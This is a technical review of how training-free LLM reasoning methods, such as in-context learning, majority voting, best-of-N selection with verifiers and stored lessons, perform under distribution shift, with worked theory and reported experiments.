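# How well LLM reasoning methods that avoid fine-tuning hold up under distribution shift

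## Frozen models, ways of adapting them, and kinds of distribution shift

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and billions of numerical weights determine how it responds. Developers set the weights by pretraining the model on a very large body of text, then post-training it on example answers, human preferences and rewards for correct solutions. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further, with examples or reinforcement learning, to improve it at a particular task such as competition mathematics. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while people adapt and use it. Inference-time adaptation changes a frozen model's behaviour on a task through its context (the text it receives), its sampling, the selection of its answers or its internal activations.

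Many users have to adapt a model without fine-tuning because they reach it through an interface that hides the weights. Prompts are also easy to write and withdraw. It is less clear how well the improvements last when the test questions no longer resemble the data used to train or adapt the model.

### What distribution shift means

Distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y), the distribution of the data used to build a system, and Q(x, y), the distribution of the test data, where x is a question and y is its correct answer. When researchers fit a method on one dataset and test it on another, the first is the source data and the second is the target data.

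Every such distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each question occurs and p(y | x) is which answer is right for it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation in language technology, classifies shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, the questions change but the right answer to any given question stays the same. Under label shift, the same questions have different right answers. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Under full shift, both factors change. Reasoning benchmarks mostly involve covariate shift, since the solution of an equation does not depend on who sets it. A prompt can also turn label shift into covariate shift. If it states that the phrase is about mascara, the input differs from the software case, and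 a frozen model may cope without further training.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) measure the size of a shift by total variation distance in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of question-answer pairs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a loss of at most B, they show that the expected test loss is no more than the average training loss, plus 2B times the distance, plus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. If the loss is an error rate, B is 1, so a distance of 0.1 adds 20 percentage points to the bound, and a distance of 0.5 makes the bound too loose to rule out any error rate. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it allows for failure under shift but does not predict it.

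Nobody can compute this distance for real text because the true distribution of questions is unknown. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses substitutes that need only samples of text, such as MAUVE, a similarity score that falls towards 0 as two samples diverge, and perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts a sample. By these measures, real prompts shift significantly over time, between user groups and between regions.

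### Four datasets that can differ from the test

"Out of distribution" is unclear unless we specify which distribution, because an adapted frozen model can depend on four datasets. Each can differ from the test questions independently of the others.

Pretraining data are the largest part of a model's training data and often the least known. When developers do not publish them, researchers can only presume that a test is new, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls assumed shift. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats "in" and "out of distribution" as ill-defined for natural-language datasets, partly because test questions may have leaked into training. It uses artificial formal languages instead.

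A model's pretraining data may include plenty of physics even if the long solutions in its post-training data are mainly about mathematics and code. Developers choose the post-training data, so it helps to distinguish them from the data a user later chooses for adapting the model.

Adaptation data are the examples in a prompt, the questions used to tune an instruction, or the past attempts from which a system drew lessons. These data can cause problems on their own. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) took written memories that the model Qwen3-8B had built up on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and applied them to other tasks. The memories brought marginal gains on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but on physics questions the model was less accurate with them than without any memory. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the memories caused the loss.

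A verifier, a second model that scores the first model's solutions, can face a distribution shift even when the questions stay the same, if it was trained on another model's solutions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier on public step-by-step labels of GPT-4's solutions and used it to choose among solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model. Simply taking the highest-scoring sample was enough to exploit the verifier's mistakes. They suspected that the difference between the two models' solutions caused this, and switched to labels estimated from PaLM 2's own attempts.

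### Ways of adapting a frozen model

Some methods add text to the input to change which answers the model generates. Others choose among the answers it has generated. Steering vectors act inside the network, between input and output.

In-context learning is learning a task from examples or past attempts placed in the prompt. Those few examples are the adaptation data, and a bare instruction needs none. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that results depend heavily on the choice and order of examples. Examples close to the test question tend to help most, so some systems retrieve a new set for each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes in-context learning as adaptation to the target during use, but warns that a prompt does not guarantee the right adaptation. In *Larger language models do in-context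 learning differently* (2023), small models lost up to 36% of their accuracy when the examples came from one review dataset and the test from another, while the largest showed no significant change.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A cue such as "Let's think step by step" can prompt it without any data, so the model's skill at producing the steps must come from earlier training. Current reasoning models write long chains without a cue because their developers rewarded correct solutions during post-training. For these models, "frozen" means only that the weights stay fixed after post-training.

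Repeated sampling can be done with or without a verifier. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. It requires no training, but its accuracy is limited by whether the model's most common answer is correct, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains. Power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to the model's own probability raised to a power above 1, also uses no labels. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), it helped only where the model already had a meaningful signal. Best-of-N samples N solutions and returns the one that a trained verifier scores highest. An outcome verifier learns from the correctness of final answers, while a process verifier learns from the correctness of each step, which takes more human labelling.

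Optimised prompts are instructions that a program rewrites repeatedly to reduce errors on a training set, so they are fitted to that set much as weights are. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of this fitting with a counting task. A rule to list every item before counting applies to all inputs, whereas a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few. The paper calculates a prompt's inefficiency by multiplying its length in tokens by the average narrowness of its rules, where narrowness is the share of inputs to which a rule is irrelevant. A 200-token prompt whose rules are relevant to 90% of inputs scores 20, and a 1,000-token prompt whose rules are relevant to 40% scores 600. Narrowness is hard to measure, so in practice the method estimates only whether an edit made the rules narrower.

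Stored lessons are rules that a model writes from its own attempts and looks up later. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model answers several wordings of the same question, contrasts a majority answer with a minority one, and writes down what to do and what to avoid. For example, a problem in which Henry shares pizzas with three friends produces a lesson not to divide by three, since that leaves out Henry. The system is not given the correct answers, so a wrong majority can produce a wrong lesson.

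A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Ji and colleagues describe a method called ActAdd, which runs two prompts with contrasting meanings, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers new questions. A single pair of prompts can provide enough data to fit the vector, but the user needs access to the model's activations and some prior idea of which contrast matters.

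### Fine-tuning and training during use

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write a model's output as P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and C is the context. Fine-tuning changes θ, so its effects remain even when the prompt is empty. Prompts, retrieved documents and stored lessons change only C, and removing them restores the model's original behavior.

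Test-time training updates a model's weights during use, learning from test questions that arrive without answers. For instance, a system may train the model to be more confident in its predictions, which risks reinforcing confident mistakes. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) describe a form called test-time adaptation that reverts each update before the next prediction, and they regard it as computationally prohibitive for large language models. Even so, the method in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the weights to each query. An update requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as a forward pass, according to Ji and colleagues. Continual updates can also erase older knowledge.

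*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead separates test-time learning, which changes some lasting state of the system, from test-time scaling, which uses more computation but typically leaves no lasting change. Written memory counts as lasting state, so a frozen model with a growing rulebook belongs in the same category as a model whose weights change. This grouping is useful for studying shift because an error in a rulebook can carry over from one question to the next, whereas a vote uses nothing from earlier questions.

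### The shifts that benchmarks test

Benchmarks cover roughly six kinds of change, and a single test often mixes several:

- New domain: the task stays the same and the subject or style changes, as when a system built on reviews of existing products meets reviews of a new one.
- New task: the test calls for an operation, or a combination of operations, that the source data lacked.
- Greater length or difficulty: longer inputs, more reasoning steps, or a harder competition.
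- Changed wording or numbers: the same problem with other names, figures or layout, or with an irrelevant sentence in the middle.
- Later date: questions that involve laws, software interfaces or events newer than the training data.
- Deliberate attack: somebody writes or selects inputs in order to cause errors.

The scoring can also shift. Exact matching, a human rater and a language-model judge may favor different answers to the same question. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about benchmarks in general.

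Robustness to artificial changes may be a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificially altered images often carried over little or not at all to naturally different ones. Text may behave differently, but the trade-off is similar. An experimenter who alters problems knows exactly what changed, whereas newly collected questions are more realistic but may differ in several ways at once.

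### Gain and gap

Two quantities describe how a method performs under shift. The gain is the model's accuracy with the method minus its accuracy without it, on the same test set. The gap is the method's accuracy on source data minus its accuracy on target data. An invented example, in percentage points, shows why they need separate names.

| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap | Gain on source | Gain on target |
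|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 60 | 40 | 20 | – | – |
| Adapted frozen model | 80 | 50 | 30 | +20 | +10 |
| Fine-tuned model | 90 | 35 | 55 | +30 | −5 |

Adapting the frozen model produced ten more correct answers per hundred target questions, half the gain on source questions. Because the source score rose more, the gap between the two scores widened from 20 to 30 points, which looks like lost robustness. Fine-tuning gave the best source score but left the target score 5 points lower than before. For anyone who has to answer target questions, the gain on those questions is the more relevant measure. The gap shows how far a source score overstates performance elsewhere, but part of it may have nothing to do with the method. The plain model already scores 20 points lower on the target questions, perhaps because they are harder.

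Some definitions in the literature conflate these quantities. Fu and colleagues define a prompt as overfitting when optimisation lowers its loss on source data but increases the difference between target and source loss. The adapted frozen model in the table would meet that definition, even though its performance on the target data improved.

Taori and colleagues use a similar example to separate the quantities. One image classifier scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points instead of 14, even though it gets fewer shifted images right. Their "relative robustness" is the gain in accuracy on target data. Their "effective robustness" is target accuracy minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same source accuracy. If models that score 80% on source data usually score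 55% on target data, the adapted frozen model, which scores 50%, has an effective robustness of −5 points despite its gain of 10. In their view, a useful method should score above zero on both measures.

That expected score depends on the choice of source test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that when models have different training data, conclusions about their robustness can change drastically with this choice. A gain avoids the problem because it compares two scores from the same model on the same test set.

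### The expectation that frozen weights keep breadth

Much of the case for inference-time adaptation rests on the idea that fine-tuning narrows the range of data a model handles well, and that freezing the weights avoids this. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found that pretrained models showed effective robustness during fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports a related pattern for language. At equal source accuracy, models given in-context examples or no examples did better on shifted data than models trained by gradient descent. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on the source dataset but was noticeably less robust.

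*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parent models and found that the fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 points lower on general abilities. The eight mathematics models averaged 56.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 11.3% for their parents, but their average on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was 52.7%, compared with 71.3% for their parents. When the frozen parent received the fine-tuned model's answer as context and then wrote its own, it scored 53.8% on AIME and 69.8% on IFEval.

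Their three nutrition models, fine-tuned on English meal descriptions, replied in the user's language only 1.9% of the time when the description was in another language, compared with 77.3% for the parent models. Yet their nutrient estimates were still more accurate than the parent models', with an average error of 59.6 against 85.6. Fine-tuning improved nutrient estimation even in other languages but damaged the ability to reply in them, so whether it "narrowed" the models depends on which ability is measured.

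In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on mathematics substantially reduced its scores on three general benchmarks. The paper's own method, which the comparison omits, attaches learned prefixes to a frozen model. The reason given for the omission is that removing the prefixes restores the original model exactly. Removing a prompt does the same. But being able to restore the model does not show how well it handles unfamiliar questions while the prefix or prompt is in place, and the memories that lowered physics scores did so while they were in use.

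### The expectation that frozen models cannot exceed their training

A more sceptical expectation is that methods which leave the weights alone cannot go beyond what training supplied. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a strict version. Let A be the correct answer to question c, p̂ the trained model, and R̂ the final answer of any procedure that only queries p̂, however often. Then

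I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Long chains of thought and majority voting both fall under the theorem. If m answers are equally likely and the model holds no information about which is right, the error rate is at least 1 − log 2 / log m. For a stranger's birthday among 366 dates, that means at least 88%.

An experiment with GPT-5-mini on questions about hard-to-find facts fits the theorem. More computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model had a search tool, but without the tool, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. The theorem does not cover search, labelled examples in a prompt, or a verifier trained on human judgements, because these bring in outside information. It also matters little in mathematics, where the question already determines the answer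 and the difficulty lies in finding it.

Models can still improve despite that difficulty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information it lacks, but argue that it may hold "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. In their tests on seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability often beat standard decoding. Their theory stresses coverage, the probability that the model already gives to good answers. Snell and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit. On the hardest mathematics questions, extra sampling and search helped very little, and more pretraining worked better.

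Xu and colleagues make a separate argument about combining known concepts. Suppose a field has k concepts, every pair has its own correct result, and a frozen model with retrieved examples gets at most a share ᾱ of unseen pairs right. To reach overall accuracy 1 − δ, it must store at least (1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ) of all pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and a model that gets 60% of unseen pairs right must store 3,713 pairs to reach 90% overall. Fine-tuning could need far fewer pairs if the results follow a simple rule and the training method can learn it. But if the frozen model can infer the rule from examples and reaches 90% on unseen pairs, the bound falls to zero. Xu and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that they have no test on frontier models with equal computation.

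Zhao and colleagues make the broader claim that the distance between training data and test questions governs how well chain of thought works. This claim covers far more cases than the information theorem and is harder to test. If the training data is undisclosed, one can attribute any success on a new question to something similar in pretraining, so no result could count against the claim. Researchers can test it properly only if they know what the model was trained on or if the questions were written after training ended.

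## Theory: when voting and selection correct errors and when they amplify them

Researchers can analyse voting and selection without knowing a model's training data, using only how often the model gives each answer to a question and, where there is a verifier, the verifier's scores for those answers. A distribution shift can reduce accuracy by changing these frequencies and scores, or by increasing the share of questions on which they already favoured wrong answers.

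### The vote margin

Suppose a frozen model answers one question many times, and each sample is independent of the others. Let p(y) be the probability that a sample ends in the correct answer, and p(a) the probability that it ends in the likeliest wrong answer. The vote margin is

Δ = p(y) − p(a).

A positive margin means that the correct answer is the model's most common one, even if fewer than half of its samples are correct. For example, if 30% of the samples are correct and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, the margin is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

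With a positive margin, voting works because the correct answer's lead grows faster than the noise. Score each sample +1 if it is correct, −1 if it gives the likeliest wrong answer and 0 otherwise. After n samples the expected total is nΔ, while random fluctuations grow only with √n. The wrong answer can tie or win only if the total falls nΔ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, limits the probability of this to exp(−nΔ²/2). To push it down to δ, it is enough to take

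n ≥ 2 log(1/δ) / Δ²

samples. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove this bound and show that in hard cases 1/Δ² samples are still too few to be reliable. With k possible answers there are k − 1 such contests, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, replace 1/δ with (k − 1)/δ.

Halving the margin quadruples the bound on the number of votes needed. For two possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 150 votes at a margin of 0.2 and 600 at a margin of 0.1. The bound is conservative, since about 65 votes are enough at a margin of 0.2.

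If the margin is negative, the same calculation applies with the two answers exchanged, so the wrong answer's lead grows and each extra batch of votes makes a correct result less likely. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trace the positive case to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a larger jury is more reliable if each member is more often right than wrong. Adding members who are more often wrong to a jury of the same kind makes it less reliable.

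With two possible answers, the probability that a majority vote over three independent samples is correct is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the probability that one sample is correct. At p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

| Correct per sample | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

If a shift lowers p, the probability that a single answer is correct, from 0.6 to 0.4, voting over 11 answers goes from adding 15 points of accuracy to subtracting 15. The shift therefore lowers accuracy by 51 points with voting, compared with 20 points for single answers.

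The same fall in accuracy can also be harmless. If 40% of samples are correct and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the margin is 0.3, which is larger than before the shift. The effect on voting depends on whether the new errors are spread over many answers or concentrated on a few. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A chain of thought can therefore raise accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to outvote.

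A covariate shift can turn the gain from voting into a loss even if the model's behaviour on each question stays the same. On a benchmark with easy questions, where p is 0.6, and hard ones, where p is 0.4, eleven votes raise accuracy by 15 points on the easy questions and lower it by 15 on the hard ones. If 20% of the source questions are hard, voting raises overall accuracy by about 9 points. If 70% of the target questions are hard, voting lowers it by about 6 points.

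### Coverage

Voting needs the right answer to be common, but a good enough verifier can work with a rare one. If one sample solves a problem with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.01, a hundred samples contain at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and three hundred do so 95% of the time. If p is 0, no number of samples helps. A shift that lowers p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of samples needed for 95% coverage from 29 to about 3,000.

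The formula applies to each problem separately. If a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half, its average p is 0.5, but pass@k stays at 0.5 for every k.

Coverage is also only an upper limit on accuracy, because something still has to pick out the correct sample. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how quickly accuracy falls below that limit as the verifier makes more errors. A model with about a billion weights wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. At least one solution was correct for 77.2% of the problems, and a perfect verifier reached that accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when 10% of the verifier's verdicts were flipped, to 28.7% with 30% flipped, and to 21.1% with half flipped, which is no better than not selecting at all. A verifier that checked only the answer's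 format did about as badly, at 21.3%.

The damage depends on how rare correct answers are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by two rates: it accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Among the candidates it accepts, the share that are correct is

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

If a verifier has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and p is 0.2, 69% of the candidates it accepts are correct. If a shift to harder questions lowers p to 0.02, only 16% are correct, although the verifier's error rates have not changed. Sampling until a candidate passes does not raise this share. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the effect in practice. When human experts rechecked solutions that had passed a verifier, the proportion of false passes increased with the number of attempts the model had needed.

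Taking a majority vote over several verifier calls may not help either, because repeated calls on one candidate are not independent evidence. If the verifier accepts a particular wrong solution in 60% of calls, a majority vote over 11 calls accepts it about 75% of the time, calculated as in the table above.

### Over-selection in best-of-N

Best-of-N needs far fewer samples than voting if only the correct answer receives the highest score. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that 2 log(1/δ)/Δ samples are then enough, which means 60 instead of 600 at a margin Δ of 0.1 and a failure rate δ of 5%. They note that the model's own answer probabilities provide such a score whenever the margin is positive, but the probabilities no longer do so if a shift makes the margin negative.

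A verifier that is nearly always right can still fail badly in best-of-N selection when N is large. Suppose that 50% of a model's samples are correct, 49% are errors that the verifier scores below every correct answer, and 1% are errors that it scores above every correct answer. Best-of-N returns an error whenever the N samples include at least one of that last kind. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 63% at N = 100.

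| N | At least one correct sample | Overrated error appears | Best-of-N is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% | 92% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 37% |

As N grows, accuracy rises while the search is finding correct answers, then falls as the search finds wrong answers that the verifier overrates. The coverage formula describes both processes. On source data, these overrated answers may be too rare to notice at the usual N, so a developer might see only the rise.

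*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) generalises this from one error type to whole distributions of scores. At N = 2, best-of-N improves on a single sample if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. At large N, the result depends on whether correct or wrong answers dominate the highest scores. Together, these two conditions give four patterns as N grows: steady improvement, steady decline, decline followed by improvement, and improvement followed by decline.

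Suppose the scores follow bell curves, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. Improvement turns into decline when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The turnover point n* is very sensitive to the difference between the means. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000 when the means differ by 1, but 90 if a shift reduces the difference to 0.75. A sample size below the turnover point on source data can therefore be well past it on target data.

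An imperfect verifier slows improvement even when more samples keep helping. With perfect selection, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of samples, N, so doubling a large N roughly squares the failure rate. When the verifier's scores follow a bell curve, the failure rate falls only as a power of N, so doubling N divides it by a roughly constant factor.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 solutions per pair, and scored the solutions with six verifiers. Correct solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong solutions often varied more, which is the risky combination for best-of-N. In many settings best-of-N fell further behind perfect selection as N grew, and in some its accuracy declined.

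Their remedy is to split the scores for each question into a high group and a low group, treat the high group as correct answers and the low group as wrong ones, and stop sampling at the estimated turnover. This needed no labels and improved accuracy where over-selection had occurred. However, it assumes that correct answers score higher on average. The reverse could well happen when a verifier is used outside its training domain, and they leave that case to future work. With a process verifier, errors in the step scores can also accumulate over long solutions.

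### What agreement can certify

Voting can take less computation if sampling stops as soon as one answer has a decisive lead. But checking after every vote raises the risk of stopping on a lead that arose by chance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, and later Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) in *CITE*, solve this problem with tests that remain valid whenever sampling stops.

CITE works like a series of bets on an answer named in advance. The stake starts at 1. Each vote for that answer multiplies it by 1 + λ, and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the named answer is not ahead, the stake is unlikely ever to become large. For an overall error of 5%, the stake must reach 60, and 33 votes to 8 are enough when λ = 0.2. The full method averages over several values of λ and also checks that no unseen answer could be more common. The number of samples it needs grows mainly as log(1/ε)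 divided by the square of the lead, where ε is the permitted error. No valid test can use far fewer samples unless the named answer is rare.

These tests certify that an answer is the model's most frequent one, which Ota and colleagues call "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a valid test will eventually certify the wrong answer.

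Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that this is unavoidable for voting. They return to the +1 and −1 scores, exchange the right and wrong answers, and use a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's. If a wrong answer a is the most common, the probability that n votes return the right answer y is at most

[1 − (√p(a) − √p(y))²]^n.

With p(a) = 0.6 and p(y) = 0.1, this is below 1% after 20 votes. Agreement therefore becomes overwhelming in both cases, and without labels we can see the size of the lead but not whether the margin is positive or negative. Across a benchmark, more votes cannot lower the error rate below the share of questions with a negative margin.

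To see how large that share might be, Li and Long drew nine answers to each MATH500 problem from two small models, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Outcome of nine votes | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer outvotes the right one | 28.4% | 27.2% |
| – of which the right answer appeared at least once | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Tie for the lead | 1.0% | 2.0% |

On about a fifth of the problems, then, the right answer never appeared, so no selection method could have picked it from those samples. Nine votes give a noisy estimate of the margin, so some of these problems may have a small positive margin that more votes would reveal. Overall, voting still raised accuracy over a single answer by about 3 points for gpt-4.1-mini and 7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

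Low agreement can still be a useful warning sign. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the top answer's lead was weaker and more variable on harder MATH500 problems. But this is a correlation, and the relationship between such signals and correctness can reverse. In Althoubi's experiments, a higher probability on the model's answer could predict a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on, even with the same weights.

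### What a guarantee under shift requires

A guarantee of accuracy on target data needs labelled target data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a simple version. Take m′ labelled questions from the target distribution and run the system n′ times on each. With probability 1 − δ, its true target accuracy is no lower than its measured accuracy minus

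(1 + 1/√n′) · √(log(2/δ) / (2m′)).

At 95% confidence and 64 runs per question, the deduction is about 15 points with 100 questions and 5 points with 1,000. The paper studies models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but the proof requires only that nobody used the target sample to choose the system, so it also covers a frozen model with a fixed prompt and voting rule, if each run is one complete vote. Without labelled target data, the bounds do not hold under domain shift.

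Using the labelled questions to choose a prompt or a number of votes breaks that condition. When Li and Long picked the best of 25 configurations of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a standard 95% upper limit on the chosen configuration's error was too low in 22.5% of trials. Their own certificate corrects for the choice and never failed in 12,000 trials, but its limits are loose. With 659 labelled questions, it certified an error rate of at most 10.9% for a system whose measured error was 3.9%. The certificate also applies only to the distribution that supplied the labelled questions.

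None of these theorems predicts how a real shift will move the margin. That depends on which wrong answers a particular model favours on the new questions, so it has to be measured. Checking whether voting helps takes fewer labels than certifying an accuracy, because voting and single answers are compared on the same questions and the shared difficulty cancels out. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Li and Long needed 397 MATH500 problems to establish that nine votes beat one, whereas bounding the two error rates separately would have taken more than 9,000. For gpt-4.1-mini, the difference was too small to establish even with all 500 problems.

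## Experiments with models whose training data are fully known

Outsiders can seldom be sure that a question is new to a large language model, so some researchers train small models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as fitting a linear function or rotating the letters of a string. They then test the models with the weights frozen. Because they generate every training example themselves, they know exactly which functions, operations and lengths a model has never seen, and they can change one of these at a time. The drawback is that the tasks and training are much narrower than those of a general language model.

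### In-context learning on unseen functions

In a typical experiment, a prompt contains pairs of an input x and an output y = f(x), followed by one more x for which the model has to predict y. The function f is hidden. During training, every prompt uses a new f from some class, such as linear functions, so the model can't memorise the answer and has to infer f from the pairs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained three models this way, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One learned linear functions of 20 variables, another learned linear functions of the squared variables, and the third learned functions computed by small neural networks. Each model had almost no error on new functions from its own class. On functions from another class, its error approached that of a conventional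 model of the class it was trained on, fitted to the prompt's examples by gradient descent. For example, the linear model behaved like a linear regression when given quadratic data. Its error peaked at 20 examples, as the error of linear regression is known to do when there are as many examples as unknowns.

A fourth model was trained on all three classes and then tested on four new kinds of function, including cubes and square roots. On each kind it did about as well as the best of the three specialised models, which was always the one trained on neural networks. The mixed model seemed to use whichever training function had the lowest error on the prompt. Selecting functions this way restricts a model less if its training included a flexible class, since small neural networks can approximate many functions that they don't match exactly.

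Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for this selection. Suppose the training tasks are noisy linear functions that fall into clusters. An ideally trained model then predicts with a weighted average of the clusters' functions, each adjusted to the examples in the prompt. If two clusters α and β had weights π_α and π_β in training, the prompt changes their ratio to

π̃_α / π̃_β = (π_α / π_β) · exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w).

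The first term, Ψ_μ, raises the odds of the cluster whose training inputs are more like the inputs in the prompt. The second term, Ψ_w, is at least zero when α's function has a lower error on the prompt's examples than β's. If Ψ_μ is zero and Ψ_w is 3, the odds of α rise about twentyfold. The prompt can change the weights and adjust each function, but the prediction remains linear.

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the paper's word "mild" suggests. One of them, as written, requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ to be at least 1 for every example x, but this eigenvalue is always 0 when x has more than one component. The better evidence comes from simulations with four clusters, where the weight did move towards the cluster with the lowest error.

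Three tests on Llama-3-8B, a general language model from Meta, gave results that fit this account. In the first, the examples in each prompt classified sentences by sentiment, subject or location, using meaningless labels such as "RqF". The model increasingly followed the right criterion as the number of examples grew. In the second, the correct output was an ordinary answer, such as a word's antonym, spelled backwards. The model more often reversed the query word itself, which is probably a more common task in its training data. In the third, a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels based on 30 of the 4,096 numbers that the model uses to represent each word. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although a small model trained on such rules could learn them. The rule has no connection to what the words mean, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that a user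 could describe in language.

Wang and colleagues showed that a model can succeed with meaningless labels by finding a similar example in the prompt and copying its label, so success with such labels doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned a new task. Small models could do this with unseen labels only if they had trained on a wide range of labels. The method stopped working when the rule behind the labels changed from linear to quadratic, no matter how many labels the model had trained on.

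### How varied the training tasks must be

Training on more tasks can improve in-context learning on new tasks from the same distribution, but not necessarily on other kinds of tasks. Wang and colleagues cite work by Raventós and colleagues in which a model needed to train on roughly 16,000 to 33,000 different linear functions before it could handle new ones from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues trained on up to a million linear functions and found no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks.

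Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead varied how different the training tasks were from each other. Each task was a linear function of ten variables, with its ten coefficients scaled so that the function was a point on a unit sphere. They drew the training functions only from a cap of the sphere, made up of all points within an angle φ of one pole. A cap of 90° is half the sphere, and 180° is all of it. After training, they gave the model 50 examples of a function from any part of the sphere and measured the model's error.

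With caps smaller than about 120°, the models did well on new functions inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where there were no training functions. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. The threshold stayed near 120° when the researchers varied the number of variables or used two, three or ten layers.

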